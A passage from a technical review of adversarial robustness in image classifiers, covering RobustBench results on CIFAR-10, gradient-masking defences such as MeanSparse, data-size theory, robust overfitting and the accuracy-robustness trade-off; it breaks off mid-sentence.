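AutoAttack can still fail on unusual classifiers, so *RobustBench* excludes three kinds. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their input, because gradient-free attacks are weaker and BPDA needs a different substitute for each defence. It excludes random classifiers because their answer to the same image can vary from one run to the next, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy. It also excludes classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image,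 because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. Defences of all three kinds may defeat standard attacks without being much more robust, but excluding them means the leaderboard leaves out some that might really work.

The 2017 network keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.76 points below the published figure. Its clean accuracy on the leaderboard is 87.14% rather than 87.3%, so the weights probably come from a different training run. Four other published defences on the same leaderboard score between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than an ordinary network. The 2017 figure was slightly too high, but most of the robustness was not an artefact of masked gradients.

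The network has also faced more attacks than most. Mądry and colleagues opened it to the public in a challenge like the one for MNIST, and *RobustBench* notes that testing new attacks on it became common practice. This makes a large undiscovered weakness less likely, though some attacks may now be overfitted to it.

AutoAttack's accuracy figures are still only upper bounds. Talluri mentions a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. But the improvement can be very small. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran a long series of attacks on one of the best CIFAR-10 networks, and the network's accuracy fell only from 71.10% to 71.00%.

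Different attacks may all miss the same adversarial examples, so their agreement does not prove that a network is robust. One small network on the leaderboard does have a proof, which certifies an accuracy of 32.24%. This is close to its 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

### The record since 2017

Several changes together raised the record from 44% to almost 74%. Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a training loss that adds a penalty when the network's output on an attacked image differs from its output on the clean one. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled photographs to the training set. Gowal and colleagues (2020) combined extra photographs with a much larger network, and Rebuffi and colleagues improved on that result with better data augmentation. Wang and colleagues (2023), Peng and colleagues (2023),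 and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) set more recent records by training on synthetic images from generative models.

The table gives the lowest accuracy that RobustBench lists for each network under any attack. The numbers in "WideResNet-34-10" mean 34 layers and ten times the standard width.

| Work | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
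| Zhang, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Wang, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng, 2023 | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
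| Bartoldson, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

(Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.)

Attacks lower the 2017 network's accuracy by 43.1 points and the 2024 network's by 20.0. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. But under attack, the best network in the table still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. It is also less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

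The table partly supports the 2017 prediction about capacity. The networks got larger, but most of the later gains also came with more training images. Peng and colleagues changed the architecture while using the same number of synthetic images as Wang and colleagues, and gained 0.38 points. Bartoldson and colleagues increased both network size and data, guided by scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the resources used in training.

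### MeanSparse

Some sources give a higher record of 75.28%. This figure belongs to MeanSparse, a method that Amini and colleagues published in 2024. It adds a step to a network that someone has already trained against attacks. For each feature a inside the network, the method measures the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, then applies

$$m(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

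where α sets how wide a band around the mean to flatten. If the mean is 1.0 and the band extends 0.1 in each direction, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1.0. Small variations near the mean carry little information about the image, so the hope is that flattening them costs little clean accuracy and removes many of the attacker's changes.

This step has the same weakness as rounding. The gradient is zero inside the band, so an attack gets no signal from those features. At the band's edge, raising a value from 1.09 to 1.11 changes the output from 1.0 to 1.11, so the step enlarges some changes while removing others.

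Testers therefore attacked MeanSparse with PGD and BPDA, ignoring the flattening step when computing gradients. The RobustBench results cover two networks for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
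| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the apparent gain disappears under the tailored attack, and the network is slightly less robust than before. Most of the improvement AutoAttack measured was probably masking. As of April 2026, RobustBench accordingly ranked the original network by Bartoldson and colleagues first and its MeanSparse version second. In July 2026, however, Bunzel still cited the higher figure, 75.28%, and called the MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10.

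MeanSparse also shows a limit of the RobustBench rules. It met the entry conditions because its gradients are zero only in parts of the network, but the standard test still overstated its robust accuracy by about two to three points.

### Vision transformers

The best CIFAR-10 result from 2025 comes from a different type of network, the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and can combine information from any patch with that from any other. Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained with TRADES, using ten attack steps per image and a mixture of real photographs and the synthetic images that Wang and colleagues had used. The clean accuracy is slightly above the 95.2% that the wide ResNet of 2017 reached without adversarial training.

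Longer training contributed more than size.

| Transformer | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Base | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After 2,000 training passes, the large transformer was 0.86 points more robust than the base version. Extending its training to 10,000 passes added another 2.80 points. The base transformer is the more efficient of the two. It does slightly better than the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues with about a third as many parameters.

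Wu and colleagues describe their result as 3.9 points better than the previous record, but they compare it with the network by Peng and colleagues. The gain over the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues is 1.26 points. The result also relies on Wu and colleagues' own run of AutoAttack. RobustBench did not list the network in April 2026, and the leaderboard had no CIFAR-10 network from after 2024 in Bunzel's July count.

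MeanSparse is a good reason to wait for tailored attacks before accepting a lead this large. Talluri also cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES can mask gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights. But nothing in the transformer is as obviously suspect as MeanSparse's flattening step, so the result may well hold up. Until others have attacked the network, 73.71% is the safer figure to cite as the record.

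### Defences that change the image first

Papers on defences that RobustBench excludes have sometimes claimed similar accuracy with far less adversarial training, or none. A recent one, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its defence applies random transformations to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. Attacks on this defence also produced recognisable pictures, which suggested that its gradients were meaningful. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" produced a catlike picture.

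*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that the original evaluation still suffered from masked gradients, and that a stronger adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 11%. An older defence, ME-Net, had also produced interpretable changes before adaptive attacks broke it. Recognisable pictures show that an attack can make progress when it may change the image freely, but they are weak evidence that it finds the small changes inside the ball.

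Purification with diffusion models is a more elaborate version of the same approach. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The defence adds random noise to the incoming image to mask the attacker's change, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. An attacker has to compute gradients through a long chain of denoising steps, with different noise each time.

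Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found two mistakes in earlier tests, which had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and purified each attacked image only once.

The second mistake is easy to underestimate. If an attacked image fools the classifier in one run out of five, a test with a single run will record it as safe 80% of the time. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies would stop this attack, because the classifier gives the correct label in four runs out of five.

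Kassis and colleagues also defeated the majority-vote versions of purification by computing the gradients correctly and taking enough random samples. Xiao and colleagues independently confirmed the weakness with a testing framework called DiffHammer. Purification may still increase the computation an attack needs, but its early scores are not evidence that it protects photographs better than adversarial training does.

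### Attacks by AI agents

Breaking an unusual defence usually takes an expert who studies its code and designs an attack for it. Carlini and colleagues (2025) built AutoAdvExBench to test whether AI agents (language models that write and run code) can do this. Talluri reports that the best agent broke 75% of the defences in simplified exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. A stronger language model broke fewer defences in the exercises (54%) but more in real code (21%), so success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on published defences.

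Talluri attributes the gap to real research code, which depends on complex libraries and on particular versions and set-ups. These are software problems more than attack-design problems, and coding agents have improved considerably since 2025, so current agents would probably do better than 21%. Reliable agents could also let RobustBench relax its exclusion of random and optimisation-based defences, which it leaves out mainly because each one needs its own attack.

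## Whether CIFAR-10 has too few training images

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) report in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that the CIFAR-10 network of 2017 correctly classified nearly 100% of its training images under attack, but only 46% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was 87%, so most of the drop from training to test images appeared only under attack.

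This robust generalisation gap of more than 50 points makes lack of capacity an incomplete explanation. The network had enough capacity to fit attacked versions of the 50,000 training photographs, but its worst-case loss was still high on the distribution they came from.

More training images usually narrow such a gap, but the number of images alone cannot explain the difference, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images and its gap is small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proposed that robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy, and that how many more depends on the kind of data. They supported this with two simple models of data and with experiments.

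### The Gaussian model

In the first model, an example x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

θ* is an unknown vector of length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise g is an independent standard normal number in each position, and σ sets its strength. The learner has to work out θ* from n labelled examples.

One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy if σ is at most a small constant times d^{1/4}. The learner takes w = yx from that example and classifies new ones by the sign of w·x. Each position alone is weak evidence of the label, but the d positions together push a new example's score towards the correct label by about d. The noise in the two examples shifts the score at random by about σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d when σ is within the limit above. Schmidt and colleagues prove that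 the error is then at most 1%, with high probability.

As in any linear classifier, an attacker can reduce the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights learned from one noisy example have a typical size of about σ rather than 1, so the attack removes about 0.8εσd, which can exceed the whole signal d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, so the signal exceeds the attack once n is larger than about 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² can grow like √d, the number of examples needed grows like ε²√d. The theorem confirms this growth rate for ε between ¼d^{−1/4} and ¼. Below that range, one example is enough for robustness too.

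The companion theorem gives a lower bound. If σ is a constant times d^{1/4} and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), hardly better than guessing. The proof works as follows:

1. Draw each entry of θ* from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ* is the average of the yx values, shrunk towards zero by the factor n/(σ² + n). Call this estimate m.
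2. Given what the learner knows, a new positive example is normally distributed around m, and a new negative one around −m, with the same spread.
3. If no entry of m is larger than ε, the attacker may subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero.
4. No classifier can separate two identical distributions, so it gets half of the examples wrong on average.

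The argument holds however the learner picks its classifier, so using a deep network or unlimited computation doesn't help. The logarithm comes from step 3, where even the largest of the d entries must stay within ε.

### Putting in CIFAR-10's dimension

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4 and log d about 8.0. The number of examples needed for robustness in the Gaussian model then lies in the range

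$$C_1 \times 6.9\,\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; n \;\le\; C_2 \times 55.4\,\varepsilon^2$$

Nobody knows which values of C₁ and C₂ would suit photographs. The model's ε is also relative to the typical entry of θ*, not the range of pixel values, so 8/255 cannot go directly into the formula.

The proofs supply constants for the model itself. At ε = ¼ and a low noise level, 222 examples are enough. But the lower bound on the number of examples needed is far below one at every noise level for which Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example gives 1% error. With their constants, the bound would exceed one example only for d above 100 billion.

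These constants are loose, and the effect also exists at smaller sizes. For d = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and ε = ¼, direct calculation gives the one-example classifier about 99% accuracy on clean data and about 52% under attack. Averaging five examples raises accuracy under attack to above 99%.

A factor of five is still modest, and it shrinks for harder problems. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) rescaled the model so that ordinary accuracy takes n₀ examples and robustness takes roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. With CIFAR-10's dimension and ε = ¼, this factor is above 1 only if n₀ is below 12, which is far too few images to learn to classify CIFAR-10. Taken literally, the model therefore predicts that robustness needs no extra training images on this dataset.

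Photographs are not drawn from Gaussian distributions, so this doesn't refute the data explanation. But the theorem shows only that too little training data can leave an accurate classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may have less noise, and that an algorithm with prior knowledge of images could need fewer training examples.

Later theoretical results support this. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a result that general bounds on robust generalisation must depend on the dimension unless the data have additional structure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a specially constructed family of classifiers for which robustness needs no extra training data if the classifier may fail on a small share of the perturbations. That helps against random disturbances, but an attacker looks for the perturbations that make the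 classifier fail.

### The binary model

The second model replaces the Gaussian noise with flipped bits. Each entry of x is +1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for its class with probability ½ + τ. The two classes have opposite patterns. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy if τ is at least a constant times d^{−1/4}. With MNIST's 784 pixels, the constants in the proof require each pixel to match the pattern about 73% of the time.

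Here too, linear classifiers need more examples to be robust. The number grows roughly as √d at the radii where they can be robust at all. Once ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one in six, however many examples it is trained on.

A threshold at zero removes the need for extra training examples, because it undoes every change smaller than 1, just as a threshold at 0.5 protects pure black and white digits. This is consistent with the thresholds that the MNIST network learned. The two data models are about equally easy for ordinary learning, but the number of examples they require for robust learning differs by a factor of about √d.

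### Training sets of growing size

Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks with PGD on increasingly large subsets of three datasets. Each subset had equal numbers of images from every class and contained all the smaller subsets. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result across several network sizes and training radii, so that the curves would depend more on the data than on any one network.

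On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, with about 600,000 training images), classifiers needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unaltered images. The SVHN results are the most informative because the dataset is large enough for accuracy to level off. Accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving at a much smaller training set than accuracy under attack did.

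They also replaced the networks' first layer with fixed thresholds. On MNIST, the networks then needed far fewer training images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the thresholds made no significant difference, which is what the binary model would suggest, since CIFAR-10 images are not black and white.

Uesato and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against FGSM repeated in 20 small steps at 8/255. The best standard training method reached 32.5% accuracy with 4,000 labelled images and 55.5% with 36,000. This 23-point gain is strong evidence that the size of the training set matters in this range, but it doesn't show how accuracy would change beyond CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

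### Robust overfitting

Part of the 2017 gap came from training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then fell to 48.6% while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

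| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In ordinary training, by contrast, clean test accuracy usually keeps improving, or at least holds steady, long after a network has fitted its training set.

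Early stopping, which keeps the network from the point where robust accuracy peaked, made plain PGD training competitive with newer methods. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, an apparent advance on PGD training. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from PGD training with early stopping, using the same attack and a similar wide ResNet. TRADES also depended on early stopping. In their own run of it, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they let training finish. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from new training algorithms.

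Choosing the peak using test images would be a form of cheating, so they also tried choosing it with 1,000 images held out from the training set. For an 18-layer ResNet, this gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best choice in hindsight. Penalising large weights or altering the training images, for example by cutting out patches, did no better than early stopping. Wider networks were more robust at the peak and at the end of training, but their robustness still fell between the two.

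*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that on CIFAR-10 the drop is severe at larger attack radii and much milder at 2/255. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, prove a bound on the generalisation error that grows with both the attack radius and the number of training steps. The bound fits this pattern, but it covers only convex losses, and their experiments use logistic regression.

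*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks individual test images and finds that those that lost their robustness after the peak were still classified correctly when unperturbed. It proposes that this happens because the network memorises noise in its training images, which moves the decision boundary closer to some test images but not past them. One would expect this from a network trained on too few examples, though it does not show how many would be enough.

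Early stopping recovers about eight points. Even at its peak, the network gets 43% of attacked test images wrong, so overtraining cannot be the main reason for the difference from MNIST.

### Extra photographs without labels

The direct test of the data explanation is to add images and leave the network alone. Labelling hundreds of thousands of photographs is expensive, but much of what robustness requires can be learned without labels. An attack succeeds either because the network already mislabels the clean image or because its answer changes somewhere in the ball:

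$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \text{share of images whose predicted label can change}$$

The 2017 network had a robust error of about 54% and a clean error of about 13%, so at least 41 percentage points of the robust error came from images where a perturbation changed the network's answer. Checking whether an answer changes does not require knowing the correct one.

The same holds in the Gaussian model. Carmon and colleagues prove that the n₀ labelled examples needed for ordinary accuracy are enough for robustness too, if the learner also has roughly n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled examples. The learner guesses labels for the unlabelled examples, then averages the examples as if the guesses were correct. Many guesses are wrong, but the average still points towards θ* if clearly more than half are right. *Robust Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for a different estimator,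 again with a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d.

Carmon and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Use it to label 500,000 extra photographs.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES.

The extra photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. A separate classifier selected the 50,000 most suitable for each class, and any photographs that closely resembled test images were removed.

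The new network reached 62.5% accuracy under Carmon and colleagues' strongest attack at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% rather than 84.9%. The two networks differ slightly in size, but the researchers attribute the gain to the unlabelled data. Using the same photographs without adversarial training raised clean accuracy to 96.4% but left robust accuracy at 0%, so extra images do not produce robustness by themselves.

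The table gives comparisons in which the type of network stays the same.

| Work | Dataset and radius (ℓ∞) | Extra images | Without them | With them | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 500,000 | 53.3% | 59.8% | 10-step PGD |
| Uesato and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 200,000 | 57.1% | 62.2% | 20-step FGSM |
| Uesato and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 200,000 | 52.6% | 53.4% | MultiTargeted |
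| Carmon and colleagues | SVHN, 4/255 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | tuned PGD |
| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 500,000 | 58.6% | 63.8% | certified |

In the SVHN comparison, which isolates the effect of labels, using the correct labels for the extra images raised accuracy only from 86.0% to 86.4%. Uesato and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 also tolerated wrong labels. Giving half of the extra images a random wrong label lowered robust accuracy by less than ten points.

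The two results for the 200,000 extra images are harder to reconcile. The gain over TRADES was five points under the weaker attack, but less than one under MultiTargeted, which Uesato and colleagues found to be much stronger. But TRADES uses a different training loss. Under MultiTargeted, the gain was 6.3 points over Uesato and colleagues' own version of plain PGD training, which scored 47.1%. The RobustBench leaderboard supports the larger figure, as Carmon and colleagues also lead TRADES by about six points there. The certified result does not depend on any attack, but it applies only at a quarter of the usual radius.

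Adding more images did not always help. When Uesato and colleagues went from 200,000 to 500,000, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, which they attributed to less relevant images in the larger set. Carmon and colleagues saw no such drop with 500,000 images from the same collection, perhaps because they selected them differently, but the first 100,000 provided about half of the total gain.

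The benefit of a larger network seems to depend on having enough images to train it on. Uesato and colleagues noticed that, with larger training sets, robust accuracy was low even on the training images, which suggested that a larger network might help. With the same 200,000 extra photographs, going from 34 layers to 106 raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3%. Without extra images, size seems to matter less. In *Generalist++* (2025), plain PGD training gave an 18-layer ResNet 44.4% under AutoAttack and a much larger wide ResNet 46.1%.

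### Generated images

The supply of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 is limited, but an image generator can produce as many images as needed. Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained networks on up to 100 million generated images. Their WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 57.14% for an earlier network of the same design trained without extra images. Wang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69% with the same design, a better generator and half as many generated images.

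The number of images matters much less at this scale. The 66.10% is only 1.9 points above what Rebuffi and colleagues got from the same design with a hundredth as many synthetic images, though their training method differed. The better generator added 4.6 points. Rebuffi and colleagues also got better results with extra real photographs than with synthetic ones, which again suggests that image quality matters.

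Experiments with generated images also test the strong version of the data explanation, which holds that 50,000 images do not contain enough information. Gowal, Wang and their colleagues used generators trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images. Training the generator, producing the images and training the classifier therefore together form one learning algorithm that uses only the original 50,000 photographs. A lower bound like the one for the Gaussian model applies to every algorithm, including this one. Because this algorithm reaches about 71%, the 2017 network's 44% must be due to PGD training making poor use of the images, not to a lack of information in them.

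These figures partly explain the 45-point gap between the MNIST network's 89.3% and the CIFAR-10 network's 44.0% under AutoAttack. Without extra images, the larger, better-trained network scores about 13 points higher than the 2017 network. Generated images add nearly 14 more, or about 30% of the gap. The remaining 19 points are unexplained. These shares are approximate because the two datasets use different radii and the benefit of extra images depends on the size of the network. More or better images might close some of the remainder, but part of it may come from photographs that change class, or become unrecognisable, within the allowed radius.

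## Whether CIFAR-10 allows a classifier that is accurate and robust

Larger networks and generated images leave about 19 points of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 unexplained. One possible reason is that no classifier could do much better. If an attacker can change an image of a cat and an image of a dog by at most 8/255 each and end up with the same picture, every classifier misclassifies at least one of them.

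In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest image with a different label. If two images are more than 2ε apart, an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε cannot turn both into the same picture.

| Dataset | Twice the customary ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
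|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.600 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(Restricted ImageNet takes images from some of ImageNet's classes and sorts them into nine groups.)

Yang and colleagues used smaller radii than usual for MNIST (0.1) and Restricted ImageNet (0.005), but the classes are also separated at the usual radii. They left out a few images with conflicting labels. One picture appeared twice in SVHN, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three pictures in Restricted ImageNet were labelled both as a cat and as a dog.

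### What separation proves

If every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a very simple rule is both accurate and robust on them. It measures the distance from the incoming picture to the nearest known image of each class and picks the closest class. An attacker who moves an image x to x′, at most r away, leaves it within r of its own class. For any other class j,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x', j) \;\ge\; \mathrm{dist}(x, j) - \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \;\ge\; 2r - r = r$$

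so no other class can come closer. On CIFAR-10, an attack at 8/255 leaves a training image within 0.031 of the original and at least 0.181 from every training image of another class.

A neural network can represent such a function too. Yang and colleagues trained a wide ResNet with access to the test images and their labels, and it correctly classified 100.00% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 99.99% of attacked ones. They acknowledge that this access is an unfair advantage and present the network only as proof that an accurate and robust one exists.

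None of this shows that training can find a robust classifier without seeing the test set. The nearest-class rule works because it has stored every image it will be tested on. For a new photograph of a cat, the stored image nearest in pixel distance may well be of a frog with a similar background.

Another of their experiments shows that separation proves little about new images. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The closest differently labelled pair in the training set was 0.125 apart, and the closest pair of a test and a training image was 0.098 apart. Both are still well above 0.063, so the proof still applies, and a perfectly robust function exists even for these meaningless labels. Yet no classifier can be right more than about one time in ten on new images with random labels. The true labels give a larger minimum distance (0.212), which Yang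 and colleagues take as a sign that real classes are better separated. But the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly differs, at 0.479 for the true labels and 0.476 for the random ones.

None of the 10,000 test images came within 0.063 of a training image from another class, so with 95% confidence the same should hold for all but about three in 10,000 new photographs from the same source. This only compares new photographs with the 50,000 training images. Some cats and dogs may lie much closer together among all the photographs that could have been in the dataset. Yang and colleagues accept that their theorem does not guarantee robustness on the whole distribution unless the sampled images represent it well.

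They blame the poor results on training methods that generalise badly. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the robust generalisation gap of a TRADES network from 42.7 to 26.5 points. But accuracy on attacked test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%. About three quarters of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the attacked training images.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

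Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that robustness can cost accuracy even with unlimited training data. They constructed a distribution for which this is provably true. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

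The first feature is moderately reliable. Each of the others is a normally distributed number with its mean shifted slightly towards the label.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak features, because the first feature alone gives only 95% accuracy.

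An attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, which moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03 and reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The same shift moves the first feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses that feature alone keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

No combination of features avoids the problem. After the attack, an example with a correct first feature looks exactly like an unattacked example of the other class with a wrong first feature. These unattacked examples make up 5% of the clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. Because it can't distinguish the two groups, it classifies the attacked examples correctly only as often as it gets the unattacked ones wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, Tsipras and colleagues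 prove that a classifier with clean error δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76%.

They also compared ordinary and adversarial training on real-image training sets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy, particularly on MNIST, but with the full datasets it reduced clean accuracy. This is consistent with a trade-off that more data cannot remove, although extra photographs raised both clean and robust accuracy in experiments by Carmon and colleagues.

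Yang and colleagues answer that real images do not resemble this distribution. The proof assumes an attacker can make examples of one class indistinguishable from examples of the other, and their measurements cast doubt on this for photographs at the usual perturbation radii.

The measurements are weaker evidence against a trade-off than they seem, because samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. The ℓ∞ distance between two examples is their largest difference in any one feature, and among 10,000 noisy features at least one will differ a lot. By a rough calculation, the closest pair with opposite labels among 50,000 examples drawn with the values above would be about 4.4 apart, more than 30 times 2ε. The nearest-class rule would be perfectly robust on that sample, yet every classifier has an error of at least 5% under attack on the full distribution.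 Separation in a sample of images with thousands of pixel values therefore cannot rule out a trade-off on new images.

### Predictive but fragile features

Whether photographs contain anything like these weak features is a question for experiments. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested it by building training sets in which only fragile features point to the right label:

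1. Take a training image, say a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the changed image with the label "cat".

To a person, almost the whole training set looks mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on it in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. They made one version of the training set by choosing each image's target class at random, and another by giving all images of the same original class the same target, so that every dog was labelled "cat".

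| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results for fixed targets are more striking, because a network that learned what dogs look like from this set would label real dogs as cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The network instead reached 43.7% accuracy, against 10% for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from changes people can hardly see, and what it learned also holds for ordinary photographs.

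They also did the reverse, starting from unrelated images and adjusting the pixels until an adversarially trained network responded to them as it did to the original training images. Ordinary training on these new images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so removing fragile features from the data can give some robustness without adversarial training. When they made the new images with an ordinary network instead, training on them gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

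Ilyas and colleagues discuss two replies. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the changes may also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and found that a network can gain a little accuracy on the random-target set this way. This matters less for the fixed targets, where robust features mostly point to the wrong label. The main reply came from Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and are useless for training a new one. These examples exploit quirks of one network rather than a real pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, but maintain that useful fragile features are enough to make ordinary networks vulnerable.

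The experiments make it easy to see why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since it stops the network from using signals that predict the label. But they do not show that photographs have too few robust features to be classified well. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe data with fragile features for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, and which robust training finds but ordinary training does not.

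### Attempts to compute an unavoidable error

Some researchers have tried to prove a minimum error under attack for every classifier. One approach uses concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces even a small region lies close to almost every point. Suppose a classifier gets a share α of all images wrong. An attacker succeeds on any image within ε of that error region, so the error under attack is at least

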